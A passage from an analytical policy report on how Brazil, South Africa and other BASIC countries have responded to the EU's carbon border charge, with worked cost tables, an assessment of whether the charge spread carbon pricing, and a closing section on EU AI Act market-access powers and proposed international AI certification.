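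Before the summit, COP30's president, André Corrêa do Lago, said the forum might consider a fair, common framework for handling emissions in trade, and ways to define the climate value of particular goods. Argus Media, which reported his remarks, linked these topics to the EU and British border charges. Brazil and Australia led consultations on the forum until the end of March 2026, and it is to run for an initial three years, according to *About the IFCCT*.

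As host of COP30, Brazil had a practical reason to want such a forum, because it could offer opponents of CBAM another place to raise their objections. BASIC's request for an agenda item on trade had held up the previous year's conference. The forum has no power to change the charge. It also overlaps with the trade dialogues that governments agreed on at COP30, so officials from poorer countries have two sets of meetings to attend on the same subject.

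### Which Brazilian producers could gain

According to IISD's *Global Dialogue on Border Carbon Adjustments*, only a small share of Brazil's exports to the EU falls under CBAM and the effect on the country as a whole will probably be limited, but a similar charge in the United States could do much more damage.

Some producers might benefit from the charge. *The EU carbon border adjustment mechanism*, a modelling study of Brazil, finds that it would improve the trade balance of the country's energy-intensive industries, because producing their goods emits relatively little carbon. But the study analysed the mechanism while it was still a proposal, and it attributes much of this advantage to clean electricity. The final rules count emissions from electricity for cement and fertilisers but not for steel or aluminium, so Brazil's hydropower does not reduce the charge on those metals.

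Brazil would therefore gain from a stricter CBAM that counted emissions from the electricity used to make aluminium. A smelter uses roughly 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of aluminium. Generating that electricity emits 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that runs mainly on hydropower, at 0.1 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and 13.5 tonnes with coal power, at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At a carbon price of €75 a tonne, counting these emissions would give the cleaner smelter an advantage of up to €900 per tonne of aluminium. India and much of China rely on coal power, so they would want the EU to keep the current rule.

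Charcoal gives some Brazilian ironmakers an advantage under the present rules. Ironmakers need carbon to remove the oxygen from iron ore, and most get it from coal. Those Brazilian producers instead use charcoal from planted eucalyptus, and the EU counts the resulting carbon dioxide as zero if the wood meets its sustainability criteria.

One such producer is Aço Verde do Brasil, which has the lowest emissions per tonne of any steelmaker in the country, according to Eurometal's *CBAM introduces uncertainty, adjustment challenges for Brazilian exporters*. It makes 260,000 to 300,000 tonnes of pig iron a year through an affiliate and sends half of it to Europe. It also hopes to sell finished steel there.

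The example below compares coal-based steel with charcoal-based steel, using a hypothetical 0.5 tonnes of counted emissions for the charcoal-based steel. It uses the same EU benchmark as before and a constant carbon price.

| Carbon cost per tonne of steel, at €75 per tonne of CO2 | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Imported coal-based steel, 2.2 tonnes of emissions | €64.82 | €165.00 |
| EU steel made exactly at the benchmark, 1.37 tonnes | €2.57 | €102.75 |
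| Imported charcoal-based steel, 0.5 tonnes | €0 | €37.50 |

The charcoal producer has almost no advantage over the European plant in 2026 but an advantage of about €65 in 2034. Its bill cannot fall below zero, so in the early years it gains little from its low emissions. A European plant with the same emissions would have spare allowances for 0.836 tonnes, which it could sell for about €63. Brazil's cleanest exporters thus have their own complaint about CBAM, which disappears as the EU withdraws free allocation. They would lose from the Commission's proposal to delay that withdrawal until 2038.

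They also need verified data to avoid the EU's default values. AlCircle's *CBAM pushes Brazilian aluminium and steel exporters to accelerate emissions certification* reports that some Brazilian steelmakers began preparing in 2023 while others put it off. Certification can take about six months, according to DatamarNews. A company must report average emissions, so it cannot attribute all the benefit of its charcoal to the steel it sells in Europe. The chief executive of Aço Verde do Brasil said that methods and calculations were "still being defined". Most of Brazil's large steelworks use coal and face much the same charge as competitors elsewhere.

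Brazil therefore has less interest than India in getting rid of CBAM, but it has still signed BASIC's statements and objected repeatedly at the WTO. This makes sense because a general objection to unilateral measures also helps to defend Brazil's beef and soya exporters, who have far more to fear from EU rules than its steelmakers do.

Brazil's interests diverge further from its partners' over what should replace the present charge. If the EU applied differentiated responsibilities by halving the carbon price for developing countries, the 2034 bill would fall by €82.50 for the coal-based steel in the example but by only €18.75 for the charcoal-based steel. The Brazilian producer would lose half its advantage over a coal-based mill in India or China. Cheaper verification and more accurate default values would help the producer more, and Brazil can pursue both with the EU in the coalition it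 chairs.

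## South Africa: a threatened complaint and an existing carbon tax

South Africa began taxing carbon in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed its carbon border charge. In 2024 South Africa's trade minister said he was considering a complaint at the World Trade Organization, but the government had not filed one by mid-October 2026. The carbon tax gives South African exporters little protection from the EU charge, because companies pay the tax on only a small part of their emissions.

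### Coal, metals and the estimates of losses

The EU bought 19% of South Africa's exports in 2019. Gasealahwe, Makrelov and Ragavaloo (2024) put the exports covered by CBAM at about $1.5 billion, or 1.6% of the country's total exports, in *Carbon taxation in South Africa and the risks of carbon border adjustment*, a note published by the country's central bank as their own views. A trade war over the charge would therefore put far more trade at risk than the charge does.

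The main estimate comes from a 2022 model that assumes a carbon price of $75 from 2026 and counts only direct emissions. In 2030, South Africa's exports to the EU would be 4% lower than without CBAM, and its GDP 0.02% lower. A few industries would be hit much harder, with steel exports to the EU falling by 31%, aluminium by 16% and cement by 44%.

The same model gives much larger losses if the EU extends the charge to all goods and services and to emissions from electricity and other inputs. Exports to the EU would then fall by 35%, and aluminium exports by 63%.

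Aluminium is hit so hard in this version because South Africa makes most of its electricity from coal. The finance ministry has proposed a benchmark of 0.94 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for the country's power stations. If the smelter in the Brazilian example used electricity with emissions at that rate, counting them would add about €1,058 to the charge on each tonne of aluminium. South Africa therefore has a strong interest in keeping the rule that leaves out emissions from electricity, which the operators of Brazil's hydropowered smelters would like to change.

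Some larger estimates cover more than CBAM. Net Zero Tracker's *Carbon Competitiveness* estimates that 422,000 South African jobs depend on exports to places that have border carbon charges or are preparing them, but this includes exports that CBAM does not cover. In a separate model, South Africa's GDP is 0.3% lower in 2030 if every country adopts a similar charge. Much of that loss comes from electricity sold to neighbouring countries, and South Africa sells no electricity to the EU.

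### From a threat to a request

Ebrahim Patel, then the trade minister, began by raising the matter with other governments. BusinessLIVE's *SA to challenge EU over ‘unilateral’ emissions regime, says Patel* (2024) reported in February that he would challenge the EU over the charge at a trade meeting in Abu Dhabi later that month. He objected that the charge ignored different levels of development and imposed "a one-size fits on all firms across the world" (quoted in Roelf and Abnett, 2024).

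On 22 May 2024 Patel said South Africa was considering a formal WTO complaint, but he told Business Day (2024) that a negotiated agreement was "first prize". "Failing everything else, we would be obliged to take the next step", he said in remarks carried by Metropol TV.

According to Fabricius, Patel also argued that CBAM could not be considered compliant with WTO rules because the WTO had not approved it. This argument is weak, since governments do not need the WTO's approval before they pass a law. A WTO panel rules on a measure only if another member complains, and Patel was putting off that step. He said South Africa was consulting other countries about a possible challenge. A joint complaint would have formed at least a modest coalition against CBAM, but none followed.

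Patel's department made a similar case to the British government in June 2024, calling border charges "punitive" and asking for cooperation instead (Bloomberg (2024)). By November Parks Tau had succeeded him. Tau said developing economies needed to challenge CBAM at the WTO, but also saw significant opportunities for South African industry in the global move to cleaner production (Parker (2024)).

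In August 2025 the trade department made a more modest request, writing to the European Commission to ask it to reconsider its plans for the charge and give South Africa the flexibility the Commission had just promised the United States, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Wants Same EU Carbon Border Tax Flexibility as US* (2025). Five months later India obtained a clause in its trade agreement promising equal treatment, which South Africa had only requested by letter. South Africa is also missing from the reported list of third parties in Russia's WTO case.

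If the EU returned the revenue to the countries whose exports it charges, South Africa would probably gain more than it could from such flexibility. Its government would receive €64.82 in 2026 for the tonne of steel in the earlier examples, without taxing steel sold at home.

But the exporting country would then get the money whether or not it had a carbon price. This would remove the revenue argument for introducing one and give the EU a reason to refuse besides wanting the money for its own industry.

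### The partnership with the EU

South Africa and the EU signed a Clean Trade and Investment Partnership in Johannesburg on 20 November 2025. It covers renewable energy, electricity grids, clean fuels and raw materials. Jackson, Benedetti Michelangeli and Medinilla describe it as a memorandum of understanding, and Agence Europe's *EU signs its first ‘clean’ trade and investment partnership with Pretoria* adds that it is not a traditional, legally binding trade agreement.

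The commitments described in EEAS's *EU-South Africa* mainly aim to make it easier for European companies to invest, for example by promoting projects through existing investment portals. The EU hopes a better business climate will attract public and private money, but the commitments do not promise a particular sum. On the same day, the two sides signed a separate agreement on minerals and new projects under Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme (CDE Almería (2025)).

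Officials and companies held their first meeting under the partnership in March 2026. South Africa's deputy trade minister called it "a strategic evolution" in economic relations with the EU, according to SAnews' *SA-EU hold inaugural Clean Trade and Investment Partnership dialogue* (2026). South Africa plans to build about 14,500 kilometres of power lines over the next decade, which is an opportunity for European investors.

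A non-binding partnership cannot change what an importer owes under EU law. Investment could eventually lower the CBAM charge by making South African goods cleaner, but only if it cuts emissions that the EU counts. New power lines could bring more renewable electricity to a steelworks or smelter without reducing its customers' charge, because the EU does not count emissions from that electricity. Clean fuels are more promising, since a steelworks that replaced coal with hydrogen made from renewable power would cut its direct emissions. That would take years, and importers have been liable since January 2026.

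The partnership therefore doesn't address South Africa's objection to CBAM. *Long walk to realism* (2025), from the European think tank ECFR, had already pointed to a disconnect between the EU's ambitions for the relationship and a charge that threatened South African exports. The partnership also wasn't a reply to the August letter, because the EU had announced the new model at a summit in March. It may have given the South African government a reason not to file a complaint, but only the timing suggests this.

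### How the carbon tax works

The government began consulting on a carbon tax in 2010, and the Carbon Tax Act took effect on 1 June 2019. The headline rate started at 120 rand (R120) per tonne of carbon dioxide. It rose from R236 to R308 on 1 January 2026, as Creamer Media (2026) reports, and is due to reach R462 in 2030. Assuming 20 rand to the euro, R308 is €15.40, about a fifth of the EU price.

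Few companies pay anything close to that, because the law exempts most of their emissions. In the first phase, which ran to the end of 2025, almost every taxpayer got a basic allowance of 60%. National Treasury's *Carbon Tax Discussion Paper* (2024), from the finance ministry, lists the additions for a plant with emissions from industrial processes:

| Allowance in the first phase | Share of emissions exempt |
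|---|---|
| Basic allowance | 60% |
| Process emissions that are hard to avoid | 10% |
| Exposure to foreign trade | up to 10% |
| Lower emissions than the industry benchmark | up to 5% |
| Taking part in voluntary carbon budgets | 5% |
| Buying offset credits from projects elsewhere | up to 5% |
| Maximum | 95% |

At the original rate of R120 per tonne, a company could therefore pay as little as R6 and no more than R48. Eskom, the state electricity company and the country's largest emitter, paid nothing because it could deduct an electricity levy and its renewable energy costs from the tax.

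The allowances also weaken the incentive to cut emissions, because they are percentages of what a plant emits. South Africa's headline carbon price is higher than China's, but a steelworks with a 95% tax-free allowance that avoids one tonne in 2026 saves tax on only a twentieth of a tonne, or €0.77. A Chinese steelworks that avoids a tonne can save or earn about €12, even if it gets nearly all its permits free.

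The Treasury's modellers predicted that the tax would cut emissions by 13 to 14.5% by 2025, compared with having no tax. They assumed that the allowances would shrink by ten percentage points a year from 2021, but the government extended the first phase by three years, so the prediction does not show what the tax achieved.

The second phase runs from 2026 to 2030. In November 2024 the Treasury proposed to cut the basic allowance to 50% in 2026 and by another 2.5 percentage points each year after that. To soften the change, it proposed raising the offset allowance by 15 points. The policy going into 2026 differed from these proposals in several material ways, according to *Navigating Phase Two of the Carbon Tax*, a note by the law firm Webber Wentzel. The 2025 budget, for example, raised the offset allowance by only five points (Fastmarkets, *South Africa to increase carbon offset allowances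 for carbon tax*, 2025). The Treasury also planned to abolish the carbon-budget allowance, which is worth five points, so the two changes together would leave the maximum total allowance the same.

### What the tax would take off the EU bill

South Africa's carbon tax should meet the EU's basic conditions for a deduction, because it is compulsory and applies wherever the goods are sold. The size of the deduction depends on how much of a plant's emissions the tax's allowances exempt.

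| One tonne of steel in 2026, 2.2 tonnes of emissions, certificates at €75 | Tax paid in South Africa | EU bill after the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate on all emissions | €33.88 | €30.94 |
| 60% of emissions exempt | €13.55 | €51.27 |
| 85% exempt | €5.08 | €59.74 |
| 95% exempt | €1.69 | €63.13 |

The deduction would cut the EU bill roughly in half for a company paying the headline rate, but would barely reduce it for one with the maximum allowance. Companies that use offset credits pay the seller of the credits, and the EU may not count that payment as a carbon price.

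Raising the headline rate will not close the gap. With 85% of emissions exempt, the tax on this tonne of steel would rise to €7.62 in 2030. The EU bill before the deduction would rise to about €112, because EU law withdraws free allocation faster than South Africa plans to raise its tax. The South African treasury's share of the total carbon cost would fall from about 8% in 2026 to about 7% in 2030.

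### The argument for keeping the revenue at home

Gasealahwe and her co-authors want a higher and more effective carbon price "to drive the green transition and avoid revenue leakage", meaning the loss to the EU of money that South Africa could have collected. They suggest using the revenue for clean investment and to offset some of the harm from a higher tax. *SA's low carbon taxes will send money to EU coffers* (Erasmus, 2023) had already made the point about lost revenue in the South African press.

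In its 2024 paper, the Treasury called the EU and British charges "tangible examples of a transition risk" and also saw opportunities for green industry. But it proposed keeping the 10% process allowance until 2030 for steel, cement and other industries that struggle to cut emissions, to give them more time. It cited the coming border charges alongside this proposal.

For steel sold to the EU, the allowance saves the steelworks €3.39 per tonne in 2026 but adds the same amount to its customer's EU bill, so there is no net benefit. The same is true of the allowance for exposure to foreign trade, which exists to protect exporters. Both still help the steelworks on everything it sells elsewhere, so the Treasury's choice makes sense for the industry even though it gives up revenue to the EU.

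### What CBAM could have changed

CBAM cannot have caused South Africa's carbon tax, which had been in force for two years when the Commission proposed CBAM in July 2021. It could have influenced the tax rates. The government announced steep rate increases to 2030 in its 2022 budget and made them law that year, after the EU had proposed CBAM but before it adopted it.

The Treasury attributes those increases mainly to South Africa's targets under the Paris Agreement, with good reason. It cites an International Monetary Fund study suggesting that the country would need a carbon price of about $120 by 2030 to meet its targets if it used no other policy. The planned headline rate for 2030 is less than a quarter of that price.

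The way South Africa handled the allowances also suggests that its main aim was not to collect revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. The allowances largely determine how much an importer can deduct from the CBAM charge, so a government seeking that revenue would have cut them first. Instead, the 2022 budget that set out the higher rates also extended the tax's first phase, with its allowances of up to 95%, until the day before importers became liable for CBAM.

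## The four countries compared: did the EU charge cause the new carbon prices?

By early December 2026 none of the four countries had retaliated against CBAM, and each had either a carbon price in force or a law providing for one. Their steelmakers pay between zero and about €6 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| | China | India | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports that CBAM covers | 3.5% of exports to the EU | About a tenth of exports to the EU | A small share of exports to the EU | 1.6% of all exports |
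| Strongest threat | "All necessary measures" | New regulations to hurt European businesses | A law permitting retaliation against foreign environmental rules | A WTO complaint |
| Retaliation against CBAM | None | None | None | None |
| Concession from the EU | None announced | A promise of any flexibility the EU gives others | A rebalancing clause that may cover CBAM | None, apart from a non-binding partnership |
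| Carbon-pricing instrument | Intensity-based ETS | Intensity-based credit scheme | ETS with a cap, not yet operating | Carbon tax |
| First plans | 2011 | 2022, building on a 2001 energy law | 2009 | 2010 |
| What steelmakers pay per tonne of CO2 | About €0.36 at a mill 3% short of allowances | Nothing before trading starts | Nothing before about 2030 | €0.77 to €6.16, depending on tax exemptions |

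The shares in the first row have different denominators, so they rank the four countries only roughly. *The EU CBAM's real impact on India* (Assous, Barré and Oscari, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for India, €5.09 billion in 2025 or 8% of the country's exports to the EU. By any of these measures, the charge is small for a whole economy. *The EU's CBAM* (Dolphin and Ferrucci, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, puts the effect at no more than 1.2% of any country's exports to the EU, but adds that the costs could be sizeable for steel and aluminium. This helps explain why the charge attracts so much political attention. The small total helps explain why none of the four has retaliated.

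India, whose steel is unusually carbon-intensive, has criticized the charge most harshly. Brazil, where some ironmakers could gain from the charge, wrote its retaliation law mainly with farm exports in mind. India and Brazil got their clauses while closing large trade agreements that the EU also wanted, not through harsh criticism, whereas South Africa asked for flexibility in a letter. China has the most power to hurt European companies, as it showed with the Airbus orders in 2012, but it sells so little steel to Europe that it has not yet thought CBAM worth fighting over.

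### A forecast of the opposition

Before the charge became law, Overland and Sabyrbekov (2022), in *Know your opponent*, tried to predict which countries would resist it most. They scored 48 countries that were among the EU's main export markets and also sold it goods on the CBAM list. A country scored higher if covered goods made up a large share of its exports to the EU, if it bought a lot from the EU and could therefore hurt it, if it emitted a lot of carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP, if it had started many WTO disputes, or if its public worried little about climate change. It also scored higher if its residents filed few patents, which Overland and Sabyrbekov took as a sign that its industry would struggle to adapt. They weighted these factors equally and scaled the result from 1 to 100.

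China scored 88 on the index, India 86, South Africa 73 and Brazil 53. That order fits the record fairly well, since China and India have been the most hostile and Brazil the most willing to work with the EU. The scores also fit two countries outside BASIC. Russia, which scored 82, brought the only WTO complaint, and the United States, which scored 96, has pressed the EU hardest for relief. The size of each country's bill would have been a poorer guide to its opposition. Assous and colleagues estimate that if trade stays as it was in 2025, Turkey will owe the most in 2034, followed by China, Ukraine, Russia and India. Of these five, only Russia has filed a WTO complaint.

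The index did worse on Ukraine and Japan. Ukraine scored 99, but it depends on European support in its war with Russia and is in no position to start a trade dispute. Japan came last with a score of 1, although Overland and Sabyrbekov acknowledged that it was already one of the loudest critics. China's high score also depends on what the index includes. In a version based only on trade and WTO disputes, China scores 4, the same as Brazil.

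A single scale of hostility also cannot describe a government that objects to the charge while adapting to it, as all four have done. The paper's practical advice has held up better. It was that if the EU could win over China or the United States, other countries would find it harder to resist. The EU has since founded a carbon market coalition with China and promised the Americans flexibility, so it has avoided a repeat of the dispute over airline emissions, when it faced both at once.

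### Four tests of cause

The EU's charge could have affected whether a country priced carbon, when it did so, or how much it made firms pay. The evidence for each effect would be different.

If CBAM influenced carbon pricing, governments should have adopted new plans, or sped up old ones, after the Commission first raised the idea in 2019. They should have started with the industries on the EU's list, because a carbon price on paper mills does not help steel exporters. Officials should have cited the charge as a reason, preferably before the decision and to an audience they were not trying to impress. Countries that sell a lot to the EU should also have adopted carbon prices more often than countries that sell it little. The first three tests can be applied to each country separately, but the fourth requires comparing countries.

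| | Timing | Industries | Official reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Extension came after CBAM, but China had announced it in 2015 | Match the EU's list | No public statement |
| India | Law came after the EU's proposal | Steel came late, paper and textiles early | An unnamed official said CBAM "hastened" the scheme |
| Brazil | Law came after CBAM, but the plans are older | Coverage depends on a plant's emissions | Links to CBAM mostly came after the law passed |
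| South Africa | Tax came before CBAM | The tax is much broader than the EU's list | The Treasury cites CBAM as a risk but the Paris Agreement as the main reason |

No country passes all three tests. India has the strongest evidence of motive but the weakest match of industries, and the reverse is true of China. The evidence in both countries is more consistent with an existing plan moving faster than with a new idea. Even the Indian official's remark needs some caution, because India's government has called CBAM unjustifiable discrimination and can sell a carbon price at home more easily as a counter to the EU than as a cost to industry.

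Brazil's law might have passed without CBAM, and South Africa's tax certainly did. CBAM could still influence the price firms end up paying in both countries, but it has not visibly done so yet.

The comparison with other countries is harder because carbon pricing is spreading widely, for many reasons. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies worldwide, seven more than a year earlier. All large middle-income economies now have one or are planning one. India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have started new schemes, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025*.

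Overland and Sabyrbekov estimated that Japan had little to lose from CBAM, yet it started an emissions trading system in the same period as more exposed countries. Serbia is a difficult case because it sells steel and electricity to the EU but also wants to join, and members have to take part in the EU's carbon market anyway.

### Exposure to the charge and the spread of carbon pricing

Economists have studied the question with models of what governments should do and with data on what they did. The newest model is by Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, in an article scheduled for November 2026. *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), explains that the model combines trade simulations for 43 countries and 56 sectors with game theory. Each government in the model either lets its exporters pay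 the EU or adopts a carbon price and joins a coalition, depending on its economic interest and on which countries have already joined.

In a University of Würzburg model, CBAM encourages other countries to adopt carbon prices under a broad range of assumptions, but China would do so only if the price were below $20 a tonne. Chinese allowances trade far below the European price, at about €12 (roughly $14), which is at least consistent with the model. Extending the charge to more sectors could lead more countries, including the United States, to adopt carbon prices.

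*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, 2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, is the main study of countries' actual behaviour. It uses data for 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and finds that those with more trade at stake under CBAM became more likely to adopt carbon pricing after 2019. On average, one more percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2%.

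This is the best evidence that the charge has had an effect, because a general trend towards carbon pricing would not by itself explain why the more exposed countries moved further. But the Serbian objection still applies. The countries most exposed to CBAM include several of the EU's neighbours, some of which have been adopting EU climate law to join the bloc. If the pressure to do so also grew after 2019, it caused some of the effect attributed to CBAM.

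The result is also weaker evidence about the BASIC countries than about smaller economies close to Europe. CBAM goods are a small share of exports for most of the four, so an effect of this size would change their odds only slightly. Bahí and colleagues also find the response concentrated in high- and upper-middle-income countries. That group includes China, Brazil and South Africa but not India, the only one of the four where an official has credited CBAM with speeding things up. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) suggests that poorer governments have barely responded because they lack administrative and fiscal capacity. India already had an agency for industrial energy efficiency, which may be why it could act when others at its income level did not.

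*The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the incentive is worth to China. It models the world aluminium and steel markets using data on individual plants and a carbon tax of $100 a tonne. If China joined Europe in charging the tax without border adjustments, the Chinese economy would lose $19.69 billion, not counting any climate benefit. With border adjustments, it would lose $18.22 billion, about 7% less. Part of that saving comes from China's own border charge, which would protect its producers from untaxed imports.

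A 7% discount can sway a government that is already close to a decision, but probably not others. In this model, if only Europe taxes carbon, adding a border charge increases the cut in global emissions from 17.12 to 18.45 million tonnes. If China taxes carbon too, the cut exceeds 330 million tonnes. The case for CBAM as climate policy therefore depends much more on whether other countries follow than on its direct effect, and the charge gives China, the most important of them, only a weak incentive to do so.

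Earlier work was more optimistic but had less evidence. In 2023 Clausing and Wolfram argued that border adjustments could encourage countries to strengthen their climate policies, but warned of risks such as subsidy races. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* then showed that governments had increased their use of carbon pricing, especially since the EU turned to CBAM. This finding meets the timing test but none of the others, and Clausing and colleagues later described the pattern as a "coincidence" of the two developments.

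CBAM probably sped up some decisions, most clearly in India and perhaps in China, but the evidence that it caused any of the four countries to adopt carbon pricing is weak.

### Clean goods for Europe, the rest for everyone else

Exporters can respond to the charge without help from their governments by sending their cleanest goods to Europe, a practice called resource shuffling. This requires neither a coalition nor a carbon price.

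Suppose a country has two steelworks that each make 100 tonnes of steel. The cleaner one emits 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the dirtier one emits 3.0, so the average is 2.2 tonnes, as in the earlier examples. At first, each sells 5 tonnes to the EU. Then the cleaner one takes over all 10 tonnes of exports, and the dirtier one takes over 5 tonnes of the cleaner one's domestic sales.

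| Certificates at €75 | Each works exports 5 tonnes | Cleaner works exports all 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from making the exported steel | 22 tonnes | 14 tonnes |
| EU charge in 2026 | €648 | €48 |
| EU charge in 2034 | €1,650 | €1,050 |
| Total emissions of both steelworks | 440 tonnes | 440 tonnes |

The switch saves €600 in either year, which is 93% of the bill in 2026 but only 36% in 2034. The bill for the cleaner plant is close to zero in 2026 because its emissions are just above the EU benchmark.

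Shuffling also weakens the revenue argument for a domestic carbon price. In the example, the most that such a price could take off the EU bill in 2026 falls from €648 to €48, though the finance ministry would be taxing 440 tonnes of domestic emissions.

Sandbag's *The EU CBAM a two way street to climate integrity* (2025) estimates that the charge in its current scope would collect €11.3 billion a year worldwide with trade as usual, and €7.3 billion with shuffling. After subtracting what exporters would gain from higher steel and aluminium prices in Europe, it estimates that shuffling would reduce the net cost to all exporting countries from €5.0 billion to €995 million. If every trading partner had a carbon price of €50, the net cost would be €715 million.

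Sandbag wants CBAM to replace free allocation, so it has some interest in showing that exporters can cope with the charge. Its net figures also depend heavily on how far European prices rise. But it advises exporting countries to price carbon rather than shuffle, warning that shuffling would cut no emissions and might lead the EU to change its rules.

Its 2026 study of India shows how this could work. With emissions at the national average and a carbon price of €80, Indian exports would incur €762 million in charges in 2034. Assous and colleagues expect €407 million, because exporters would choose cleaner steel from existing plants. The net cost would be only €79 million. A single steelworks at Hazira, which makes part of its iron with natural gas, has enough relatively clean capacity to replace the 2.6 million tonnes of flat steel India sold to the EU in 2025.

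This approach has limits. Factories with several production lines are no longer allowed to report the emissions of only the cleanest one, so Hazira would have to adjust its operations. Indian producers of bars and other long steel would also find it harder to compete, because European mills already make most of theirs from scrap. In a more ambitious scenario where companies build new gas-based plants, India would make a net profit of €44 million a year. New plants would change how India makes steel as well as who buys it, but whether they reduce the country's emissions depends on whether they replace coal-based steel or add to it.

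Indian steel exports to the EU seem to have begun shifting toward lower-emission firms before anyone owed the charge. Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues (2026), in *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade*, matched the export records of Indian steel firms with independent estimates of their emissions. During the reporting phase, high-emission firms significantly reduced the quantity and value of their sales to the EU, while low-emission firms kept theirs steady.

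According to the paper, this is in line with what the EU intended. Whether it helped the climate depends on where the high-emission steel went, since emissions would not fall if Indian builders bought it instead. The cleaner firms kept their exports but did not take over those of the dirtier firms, so the pattern differs somewhat from the swap in the example. Weak European demand or the EU's steel quotas could explain a general fall in sales, but they explain less convincingly why the dirtier firms lost more, unless those firms sold different products.

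Verification could strengthen the charge's effect from 2026. Importers of Indian hot-rolled steel who lack plant data face costs of up to €293 a tonne that year, according to BloombergNEF's *EU carbon border tariff is reshaping industrial trade flows*. A supplier with verified data and modest emissions has a large advantage over one with no data, even if their emissions are similar.

Companies can also lower the bill by choosing different inputs. Under the rules in force at the end of 2025, scrap metal counted as having no emissions, so a company could put more scrap into goods for Europe and more ore into goods for other markets. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) calls this a loophole, and the Commission proposed counting the emissions from making scrap left over from manufacturing.

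A blunter remedy would be to charge every producer in a country for the national average emissions. In the example, the EU bill would then be €1,650 in 2034 whichever steelworks supplied the exports, so switching steelworks would not reduce it. Clausing and colleagues find that such a charge works about as well as one based on plant data. It targets emissions less precisely but gives exporters less reason to redirect their sales.

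China objects to country-based default values, and all four BASIC countries would benefit from easier verification of plant data. These requests are fair from a clean producer's point of view, and Brazil's charcoal-based ironmakers would lose badly under a national average. But making plant data easier to use also makes it easier to satisfy the EU by rearranging sales.

### Carbon prices in form and in effect

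One objection to saying that the four countries have moved towards the EU's rule is that they have copied its form without imposing its cost. The Commission makes this case itself. Its impact assessment cites an average carbon price for industry of €2.84 a tonne across 49 countries outside the EU, at a time when EU allowances cost more than €83. Accounting for free allocation would lower the €2.84 further. In the emissions trading systems that existed in 2021, industry got 84% of its allowances free.

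Counts of new policies don't show this difference. Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* describes the Indian scheme as one of the largest to start recently, covering about 477 million tonnes of emissions. Those tonnes count as covered even though they had no market price when the World Bank published its report. Bahí and colleagues likewise measure whether countries adopt carbon pricing, so their result is evidence only that formal policies are converging.

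Intensity-based schemes also let total emissions rise with output. Although firms pay little on average, a Chinese mill can still save or earn about €12 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids. That might pay for recovering waste heat, but it is very unlikely to pay for replacing a blast furnace.

Defenders of these schemes can reply that a government has to build the institutions before it can raise the price. It needs verified emissions data, a register of allowances, and companies that know how to report. Without these, a high price would encourage fraud and probably provoke strong opposition from industry.

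The EU's own history supports this reply. Overland and Sabyrbekov note that its carbon price stayed low for many years and that some high-emitting sectors got free allowances. They cite a 2020 paper by Bayer and Aklin, which found that the market reduced emissions despite the low prices. The price later rose faster than officials expected. In 2021 the Commission's modelling projected a price of about €45 for 2025 and €60 for 2030, in 2025 money, but by December 2025 the price was already more than €20 above the 2030 projection. Both the emissions cuts and the later price rise depended on the market the EU had set up two decades earlier.

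The EU can also affect how quickly other countries follow by how it credits their carbon prices. *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026) sets out options for closing the gap between those prices and the EU's. The November 2026 rules give governments a reason to sell allowances, but that reason is weak where so little of the steel goes to the EU.

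Of the four, China is most plausibly following the EU's path, since its allowance price has more than doubled and it has promised caps on total emissions. It is too early to judge India and Brazil, where steelmakers do not yet face a carbon price.

South Africa is the main reason to doubt that countries will set strict carbon prices once the institutions are in place. It has had a working carbon tax since 2019 and has more than doubled the headline rate. But it also extended the exemptions, so a steelworks with the maximum exemption still saves less than one euro for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids emitting.

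## What the record implies for safety conditions on AI market access

An AI border condition lets an AI system, or goods and services that rely on one, into a market only if the system meets stated safety requirements. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to have the most capable AI models taken off its market, and researchers have proposed much stricter conditions. The response to CBAM is some evidence of how other governments would react, although a safety condition differs from a carbon charge in important ways.

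### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

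Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

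Unlike a border check, the Act lets developers release a general-purpose model without an official's approval, and they do the first evaluation themselves. Access is conditional because it can be restricted later.

### Proposals for stricter conditions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and each national regulator would license its own developers, for example those training models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The organisation would check whether each country's laws met the standards and whether its government could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

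In a stronger version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Members would then enforce the scheme by default, and a government that wanted to stop would have to change its law. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and that a large market leaving could lead others to leave.

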